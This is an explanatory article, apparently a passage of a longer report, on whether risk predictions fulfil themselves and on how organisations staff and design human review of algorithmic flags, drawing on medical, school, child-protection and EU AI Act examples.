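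*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. About 26% woke up and left hospital alive, and 14% clearly had a poor outcome. For the other 1,431 patients (60%), nobody could observe what full treatment would have achieved. Most had died after doctors withdrew life support because of expected brain damage. The rest had died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, perhaps after less intensive care.

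The researchers asked 38 experts to review these cases in groups of three or four and estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

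The 64% figure, which the paper emphasises, includes every patient to whom even one expert gave at least a 1% chance of recovery. The typical estimate was below 1%, so the figure does not mean that most of these patients could have been saved. Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% cut-off because earlier research found that medical professionals considered it important. All the experts gave at least a 10% chance of recovery to only about one patient in 80.

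The experts may themselves have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. They recognised recoverable patients when the researchers included 30 survivors among the cases without revealing the outcome, but there is no such check on their estimates for the patients who died.

When doctors withdrew life support because they expected brain damage, they did so a median of 76 hours after the cardiac arrest. A quarter of the patients who woke up took longer than 91 hours. These were different patients, and many of those who died early had very bad test results, but doctors probably made some of these decisions too early to see a slow recovery.

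### Patients whose treatment continued

Researchers can learn more from patients who stay on life support despite a poor prognosis. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well.

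Sixteen patients had at least two bad test results in their latest assessments within the first two weeks, and none of them recovered well. Studies in South Korea and in Italy, where doctors did not withdraw treatment, also found no false alarms when two recommended tests agreed. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that one centre followed patients who stayed on treatment despite poor findings and saw no unexpected late recovery.

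This is good evidence that the tests, used carefully, detect real brain damage and do not merely bring about the deaths they predict. But with 16 patients, the true rate of recovery could still be as high as about one in five. Doctors and families in the German study also knew the test results, which may have affected care after the first four weeks. The study left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support earlier. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, so most of them probably could not have recovered.

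Waiting also mattered. In the first week, 15 patients had two or more bad results. One of them later recovered, and by the second week that patient had no bad results left.

If predictions after cardiac arrest are causing avoidable deaths, those deaths are most likely among patients whose test results are inconclusive. Fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did poorly had two bad results, so doctors had to judge the rest on weaker evidence. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis, though some of these patients may have had other serious illnesses or had said they did not want prolonged treatment.

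Some trials now try to prevent doctors from withdrawing life support too early. The protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* requires doctors to wait for a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial, before withdrawing life support because they expect a poor recovery. The assessing doctor does not know which treatment the patient received. This protects the comparison between treatments, but the prognosis can still influence whether the patient lives.

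### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In schools, a risk flag is supposed to bring students help that prevents the predicted outcome. From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to help first.

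In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions of the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. DEWS therefore sorted students well, but most of its high-risk flags were wrong.

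Some of those flags may have turned out wrong because a school helped a student who would otherwise have dropped out. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off. The system added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each student's score out of 100, and labeled the student high-risk if the total was still below 78.5.

| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% range |
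|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The high-risk label may have helped a little, or done nothing. A large self-fulfilling effect is unlikely, since even the bottom of the range is a fall of only 2 points. But this is an average for students near the cut-off, and a label might discourage someone with a much lower score. Counsellors could see the score as well as the label, so a student just above the line would have looked nearly as worrying as one just below it. The comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had seen a score.

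Perdomo and colleagues also used a method from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). They tested whether adding the DEWS score to everything else they knew about a student improved a forecast of graduation. The score is calculated from the student's data, so if it improves the forecast, one explanation is that people reacted to it. They again found no clear effect.

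A weak effect would not be surprising. Only about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave no set instructions on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what schools did. The state withdrew the scores in October 2023. On its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction tells schools to rely on local data while it considers the system's future.

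### False alarms by race

DEWS overstated the risk of dropping out for students in general, and more so for White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students scored around 35 and others around 60. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score would therefore have reached White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

Help from schools can't explain much of this error. A student with a score of 35 who has an 80% chance of graduating is 45 percentage points more likely to graduate than predicted, while the estimated effect of the high-risk label is about 5 points.

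The pattern also means that, at any given score, a flag on a White student was more likely to be a false alarm. But students of colour who were going to graduate could still have been more likely to receive a false alarm, because more of them had low scores. Suppose 750 of 1,000 students in one group graduate, and 180 of the group's 300 flags are wrong. In another group of 1,000, 940 graduate, and 48 of the 60 flags are wrong. The first group's flags are correct more often (40%, compared with 20%), but 24% of its graduates receive a false alarm, compared with about 5% in the second group.

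Both measures are legitimate. A counsellor with one tutoring place to offer needs to know how likely a particular flag is to be right. If the label itself does harm, the share of successful students who were flagged needlessly matters more.

### A warning system with organised follow-up

In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when schools also receive a plan for acting on flags. They randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, with 37,671 students in their first or second year, either to adopt the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System or to wait a year. The programme sets out seven steps for identifying and supporting students at risk.

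| After one year | Programme schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. Perdomo and colleagues mention only the fall in absence when they summarise the trial, which makes the programme sound less effective than it was.

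These results suggest that the flags were self-negating, because absence and failed courses are among the signs the programme uses to flag students. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Most schools in the programme carried out the seven steps poorly, and programme schools did not offer more kinds of help or review their data more often than the other schools. They were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students, which may have been enough to get someone to phone home about absences.

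The course results have another possible explanation. Teachers decide who fails, and a teacher who knows that a fail will trigger a review might let a borderline student pass. The reviewer's own action would then be counted as the outcome. The share of students short of credits did not change, which gives some reason to suspect this, although a student can fail a course and still earn enough credits overall. The trial was also too short to measure graduation.

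Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, found that graduation improved in schools that used the state's warning system intensively. But schools chose whether to adopt it and how often to update it. A principal who uploads data every quarter is probably also working hard to prevent dropout in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the trial.

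### What a label does to a teacher

In the trial, flags came with a plan for helping students. A flag might also simply lower a teacher's expectations. The classic test of whether expectations matter is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's 1968 experiment, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. They chose pupils at random from a Californian primary school and told teachers that a test had identified these pupils as about to bloom intellectually. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils in the youngest classes had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, though there was little difference among older pupils.

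Critics doubted that the test was reliable for such young children, and later experiments gave mixed results. Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 analysis of 18 experiments found that false information had an effect when teachers received it before they knew the pupils, but almost none when they had already known them for more than two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber's 2005 review concluded that self-fulfilling effects in classrooms are real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations match pupils' later results mainly because the expectations are accurate.

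Most of these experiments gave teachers false good news about students, since few researchers would falsely tell a teacher that a child is likely to fail. A warning might have a stronger or weaker effect. The finding about timing is relevant to Wisconsin, where counsellors received the labels as students arrived at high school, when staff knew them least.

### Where the effect is established and how to detect it

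Classroom experiments have shown that a label can make itself come true, at least on a small scale. The best evidence that a flag can prompt an action that counts as the predicted outcome comes from the Northampton County trial, where a child-protection score led to more foster placements, which such scores usually predict. After cardiac arrest, a self-fulfilling effect is plausible for patients with unclear test results, but much less plausible for those with several bad results. Researchers in Wisconsin looked for an effect of the label and found no sign of harm.

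Accuracy figures from a system already in use can't reveal such effects, however many cases they cover, so researchers need a comparison.

| Design | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Assign labels at random | The effect of the label alone, since it carries no information about the person | Acceptable only if the label is unlikely to do harm |
| Give some reviewers real flags and others none, at random | The full effect on the people flagged | Needs many people, and may miss harm to a small group |
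| Compare people just above and below a threshold | The effect of crossing the line in ordinary use | Reveals little about people far from the line |
| Continue full care despite a poor prediction | Whether the predicted outcome would have happened anyway | May go against the wishes of patients or families |

For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians or other caregivers to see the model's predictions or not, after which the hospital compares the two groups' patients. In the worked example, such a trial would show that 18% of patients died in one group and 15% in the other, even as the model's precision rose to 90%.

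## Designing the review of flags

An organisation that runs a flagging system decides how many flags reach its reviewers, who those reviewers are, and what they must do before acting. Nearly all of these decisions take up reviewers' time.

### How many reviewers the flags need

Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 sessions a day and its software flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If each flag takes a reviewer six minutes, the day's flags take 100 hours. That is 12.5 eight-hour shifts, so the company needs 13 reviewers. In general,

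reviewers = (sessions × share flagged × minutes per flag) ÷ (60 × hours per shift).

| | Flags a day | Minutes per flag | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 13 |
| Half the time per flag | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 7 |
| Twice the flags | 2,000 | 6 | 200 | 25 |
| Twice the flags, half the time | 2,000 | 3 | 100 | 13 |

If the flags double and the company hires nobody, the same 13 people can keep up by spending three minutes on each flag. The logs will still record every flag as reviewed. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, gave time pressure as one reason human oversight fails, saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

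Thirteen reviewers is also an optimistic estimate, because few people can read worrying material for eight hours straight. If reviewers spend six hours of each shift on flags, the company needs 17 reviewers a day, or about 24 employees to cover seven days a week.

A quick first look can save time. Suppose reviewers spend one minute on each of 1,000 flags, dismiss 80% of them, and spend another 20 minutes on each of the remaining 200. Total review time falls to about 83 hours, and the doubtful cases get more than three times as long as before. But a true case dismissed in the first minute never gets the longer look.

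The arithmetic would be the same for a company reviewing flags on AI agents' conduct, but the evidence below comes mostly from flags on people and may not apply to agents.

### Raising thresholds and suppressing weak flags

The most direct way to give each flag more time is to raise fewer of them. Amusa and colleagues describe two hospital systems with very different alert volumes. At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. At two Duke hospitals, alerts based on the National Early Warning Score fired 175,357 times. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day, and nurses ignored 86% of all the alerts.

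After COMPOSER was introduced, in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. The Duke alerts made no measurable difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care. Both results come from before-and-after comparisons, and the two systems differed in much more than the number of alerts. Nurses may have accepted COMPOSER's alerts because they were more accurate, not because they were rare.

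A higher threshold also misses more people. The earlier rule, that acting on a flag is worthwhile when its precision exceeds C/(C + B), can help decide how far to raise the threshold, but it should be applied to the flags the change would remove. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,070 flags were correct. Suppose a higher threshold removes 500 of them, of which 10 were correct. The precision of the removed flags was 2%, and the precision of the remaining 570 rises to about 12%.

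If the benefit of acting on a true flag is 19 times the loss from acting on a false one, the break-even precision is 5% and the hospital should drop the 500 flags. If the benefit is 99 times the loss, the break-even precision is 1% and the hospital should keep them, unless they make staff worse at handling the other flags. Dropping the 500 would let reviewers spend nearly twice as long on each remaining flag, which could save more people than the 10 who would be missed.

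Hospitals could also hide only the flags that are likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used an auditor model to estimate which of another model's predictions were wrong or unstable. They tested the idea on emergency-department records from Nashville and Boston, with simulated clinicians.

The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had many chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and 20% of warnings about other patients. A prediction could only increase their concern about a patient. When the prediction model was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who saw only the unsuppressed predictions did better than clinicians working alone. When the clinicians were more accurate, suppressing predictions did not make decisions fairer between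 groups of patients, and sometimes made them less fair.

Suppression therefore doesn't make up for a weak model. Even with a strong one, some of the gain over unaided clinicians probably comes from the model itself rather than from suppression. Brown and colleagues also note that real clinicians might trust a system differently if they knew it was hiding predictions. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians documented fewer suicide-risk assessments when no pop-up appeared than they had before the flags existed. Staff who know that a system suppresses weak flags might likewise feel reassured when no flag appears.

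### Sending flags to a dedicated team

A dedicated team can review flags without interrupting other work, and its members get more practice. One of the best-known examples is Duke's Sepsis Watch, which sends flags to rapid response nurses. Amusa and colleagues report that Duke's compliance with a three-hour treatment standard doubled after the launch. Interviews suggested that the nurses were highly engaged, but nobody published figures on how they responded to the flags. Duke introduced the model and the team at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to either one.

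A team may identify people faster than anyone can help them. Staff at Duke also used a model's list of patients likely to return to hospital, and discussed it with case managers. They could help only about a quarter of the flagged patients, because they lacked resources and clear steps to take. More reviewers would not have helped the rest. Automatic paging, as at RWJBarnabas, gets a flag to the team sooner but doesn't solve this problem either.

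Specialists may also know less about the person than local staff do, as with Gaggle's reviewers, who have never met the student. And every hand-off can lose information, as happened with the cancellation of the gun alert in Baltimore County.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a proposal that an overseer is effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions. These conditions help diagnose failures. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, knew that his patient's kidneys were failing but needed a physician to change the treatment. Michigan staff who checked fraud flags against averaged wages could dismiss the flags but lacked the weekly figures that would have shown why they should.

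The same paper argues that designers have neglected motivation, which depends on how the job is organised. A reviewer who dismisses false flags all day may find it hard to care about the next one. Rotating reviewers between flags and other casework might help, and would keep them familiar with ordinary cases.

### Recording a judgement before the score

If reviewers write down their own judgement before they see a score, the score can't influence it. The organisation can also count how often the score changed a reviewer's mind and, where the outcome is known, check whether the change was an improvement.

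Child-protection teams in Douglas County were supposed to form a view before seeing the score, and they seldom changed it afterward. It may therefore be better to have reviewers record a provisional estimate and what they are unsure about than a decision they will want to defend.

Judging first is harder with an unrequested flag because its arrival shows that the software has found a possible problem. A company could avoid this by mixing in unflagged cases and hiding which are which. In the earlier example, adding one unflagged case for every ten flags would make 1,100 cases a day. If recording a first judgement took two extra minutes per case, the daily work would rise from 100 hours to about 147, and the company would need 19 reviewers instead of 13. Recording a first judgement would be a poor use of time in an emergency, when a nurse should go straight to the patient.

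### Requiring reasons for agreement

Some systems require reviewers to explain their decision only when they override a flag, which makes following the flag easier, even when it is wrong. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove this difference in effort and create the kind of record that Uber could not show the Amsterdam court.

Reviewers' agreement with flags deserves at least as much scrutiny as their overrides. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* examined auditors who check the quality of outpatient mental-health services, before and after they began receiving AI recommendations. When an auditor agreed with the AI on an item more than 90% of the time, the share of records the auditor passed shifted sharply, up for some auditors and down for others. That share hardly changed when agreement was below 90%.

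This suggests that some auditors had started following the AI, but it doesn't show that their decisions got worse, because an auditor who used to be too lenient might have learned from it. Any organisation with records from before it introduced an AI system could easily run the same comparison and use it to choose which reviewers' decisions to look at first.

Reviewers can give reasons as automatically as they click. Doctors who override drug warnings, for example, often say they will monitor the patient, but no monitoring appears in the patient's record. A drop-down menu of reasons for agreeing with a flag would probably have the same problem. Reviewers could instead name one fact from outside the flag that supports their decision, which they would have to open the case to find.

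If that step took a minute per flag, a team handling 1,000 flags a day would need almost 17 more hours of work each day, or two more reviewers. Requiring it for a random tenth of flags would add less than two hours. Reviewers would have to decide on each flag before learning whether it was in that tenth, because otherwise they might examine only those cases.

### Showing uncertainty

Flags often look more certain than they are. Showing the model's uncertainty could, in principle, lead reviewers to look harder at the doubtful cases.

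The university admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues did not test a warning about a score's uncertainty, because officers saw only one score for each applicant. But the choice of score barely affected admissions, so such a warning would have corrected few decisions. It should matter more where reviewers follow flags closely.

Reviewers may not use the extra information even then, just as Douglas County's workers did not discuss the percentages on their screens. Explanations have also helped less than hoped. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

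Dividing reviewers' time according to the model's uncertainty may work better. Suppose uncertainty is high for 200 of the 1,000 daily flags. Reviewers could spend 14 minutes on each of those and four minutes on each of the other 800, and the total would still be 100 hours. This relies on uncertainty being high where the model is likely to be wrong. A model can be wrong with high confidence about a kind of case that was missing from its training data, and reviewers would then have the least time for its worst mistakes.

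### Rare targets and inserted test cases

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

According to *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), the effect appears when no more than about 10% of images contain a target. Researchers have since found it in trained airport screeners and in breast-cancer screening. People seem to need stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see, and they stop searching sooner when an image looks empty.

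Airports counter this with software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the picture was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they would in passengers' bags alone and get immediate feedback, and the airport learns how many test threats they miss.

For someone reviewing flags, the relevant prevalence is the precision of the flags, not the base rate. A reviewer whose flags are right 7.5% of the time is in the range where the effect appears, while school officials in Lawrence, who judged about a third of their alerts to be real issues, were outside that range. Raising the threshold for flags may therefore also help reviewers miss fewer true cases, because they would see them more often.

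An X-ray can show a gun in a bag, but a family's records may contain no single item that proves a child is in danger. A reviewer can stop reading too early, much as a screener can stop searching too early, but can also read everything and still misjudge it. More frequent true cases would do little to prevent that misjudgment.

In Pesenti and colleagues' own experiment, people did worse on the common kind of image, which is nearly the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. The 226 participants sorted 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A model had referred these images to humans for a decision, as a flagging system refers cases. Participants classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were.

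One explanation is that participants expected a mixture of answers. In the unbalanced groups, those who gave a different answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. A reviewer of mostly false flags might similarly confirm a few because dismissing 30 in a row feels careless. Pesenti and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive. Experienced reviewers usually know that most flags are false, but telling new reviewers roughly how many turn out to be right would be easy and might help.

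Test cases should transfer best to work that consists only of reading. A company could mix invented conversations in with the real ones, and 50 a day would add five hours of work. An invented patient could not be convincing at a hospital bedside. Each test also needs an agreed answer. Everyone can recognise a gun, but experts may disagree about whether a violent story justifies calling the police. If the company uses only cases on which experts agree, the tests will be easier than the real work and make reviewers look better than they are.

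Someone must also intercept a test report before anyone acts on it, since a fictional report of child abuse could send an investigator to a real address.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who misses two out of 20 has an observed miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. With 20 misses out of 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%. Tests are therefore better for judging a team, or a change in working methods, than for deciding whom to discipline.

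### Checking cases the software did not flag

Inserted tests measure only what reviewers miss among the flags they see, so they can't be used to assess how many people in danger the software never flagged. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000,000 sessions involve real danger and the software flags 40 of them. Perfect reviewers would find all 40, but the other 10 would remain among the 999,000 unflagged sessions.

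The only direct way to estimate these misses is to check a random sample of unflagged sessions, but small samples are nearly useless when dangerous sessions are this rare. A sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 10 misses. If the company checked 3,000 sessions and found nothing, the miss rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 missed sessions a day. From that result, the company could not tell whether its software was catching nearly every dangerous session or only 4% of them.

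Checking high-scoring sessions more often is more efficient, provided each session has a known chance of selection. If the company checks a random tenth of the 10,000 sessions just below the threshold and finds one dangerous case, its best estimate is that the group contains 10, although an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain. At six minutes each, those 1,000 checks take 100 hours, the same time it takes to review the whole day's flags.

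The company would still need to check some low-scoring sessions, because a model may give a very low score to a kind of danger it has not learned to recognise.

These checks invade the privacy of the people monitored, since staff read the private messages of people the software did not flag. That is hard to justify for thousands of schoolchildren a month. Hospitals can sometimes avoid the problem by counting bad outcomes already on record, such as cases of sepsis that developed without an alert. But this works only when the outcome becomes known without a flag and earlier treatment hasn't changed it.

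### Following reviewers over time

A trial that lasts a few weeks mostly measures how people respond to something new. In addition to their immediate and habituation effects, discussed earlier, Wang and Baiocchi describe a skilling effect, which is the difference between how reviewers perform when the tool is taken away and how they would have performed if they had never used it.

Suppose reviewers have 100 true cases to find and catch the following numbers after six months:

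| | With flags | Without flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers new to flags | 80 | 70 |
| Reviewers used to flags | 72 | 60 |

The immediate effect of introducing the flags is a gain of 10 cases, from 70 to 80. Habituation then lowers the total to 72, so the lasting benefit is only two cases. The skilling effect is a loss of 10, because reviewers used to flags find only 60 cases without them, compared with 70 before the flags were introduced.

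A trial that randomly showed flags on some cases and hid them on others could greatly overstate their benefit. If its reviewers had already become used to flags, it would show a gain of 12 (72 versus 60). This would be six times the real gain, because the reviewers would have become worse at working without flags.

Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing reviewers into groups that have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing new users with long-term users shows habituation, and comparing people who have lost the tool with people who never had it shows loss of skill.

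This design needs many reviewers. A team of 13 would leave only three or four in each of the four groups, so several organisations would have to run the trial together. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the tool doesn't change during the trial, which would be difficult for a company that regularly updates its software. A simpler trial that randomly assigns reviewers to have the tool or not can estimate the overall effect more precisely, but can't separate its parts.

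### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these safeguards. The AI Act's current rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

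The rule covers systems that only advise a human, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR mainly concerns decisions made without one. The rule does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

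The delay is partly due to late technical standards. As of October 2026, standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Article 14 does not limit how many flags a reviewer may receive or set a minimum time for each, so what "effectively" means in practice will probably depend heavily on the standards.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the company providing an AI system must make awareness of automation bias possible. The bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where managers set the workload and the rules for overriding. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but Article 14 does not give it the same duty on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to draw on current research and hold both the provider and the user organisation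 accountable.

They also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias usually requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Inserted test cases could help, because their correct answers are known in advance. A regulator could ask for the miss rate on these tests instead of a training certificate.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

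Even two independent reviewers may not improve much on the software. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that, in the earlier studies it discusses, people who matched faces with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone. Reviewers could still catch mistakes that are obvious from other facts, such as a match to a suspect who was in prison at the time of the crime.

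### Green's critique and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Green argues that such policies can do harm by making flawed tools look legitimate without improving them. A government can adopt a flawed tool, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and then blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

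Some later research supports the first part of this argument. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of recent experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

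The concern about legitimacy is also topical in the United States. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

One reply is that human oversight works under some conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) judges oversight by whether it reduces risk, and examines how the system's design, the overseer and the working environment help or hinder it. On this view, oversight can be worthwhile even if people miss some errors. Allegheny County's child-protection office provides evidence for both sides, since its workers seem to have coped better with scores that were too low than with wrong mandatory flags.

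Another reply is that removing the reviewer could be worse. Michigan overturned fraud findings made by the computer alone about twice as often as those with some staff involvement, although the two groups of cases probably differed from the start. But Green does not propose leaving the software unsupervised. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned human oversight works, with public review before they adopt the algorithm.

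Green's standard seems right for tools that an agency is still free to reject, and it is compatible with Article 14. It would be hard for most of the designs above to meet. Brown and colleagues' evidence on suppression comes from simulated clinicians, and nobody has run a trial of asking reviewers to justify agreement. An agency that applied the standard strictly would have to run its own trial first, or start with a small pilot in which staff see the flags but make decisions without acting on them.
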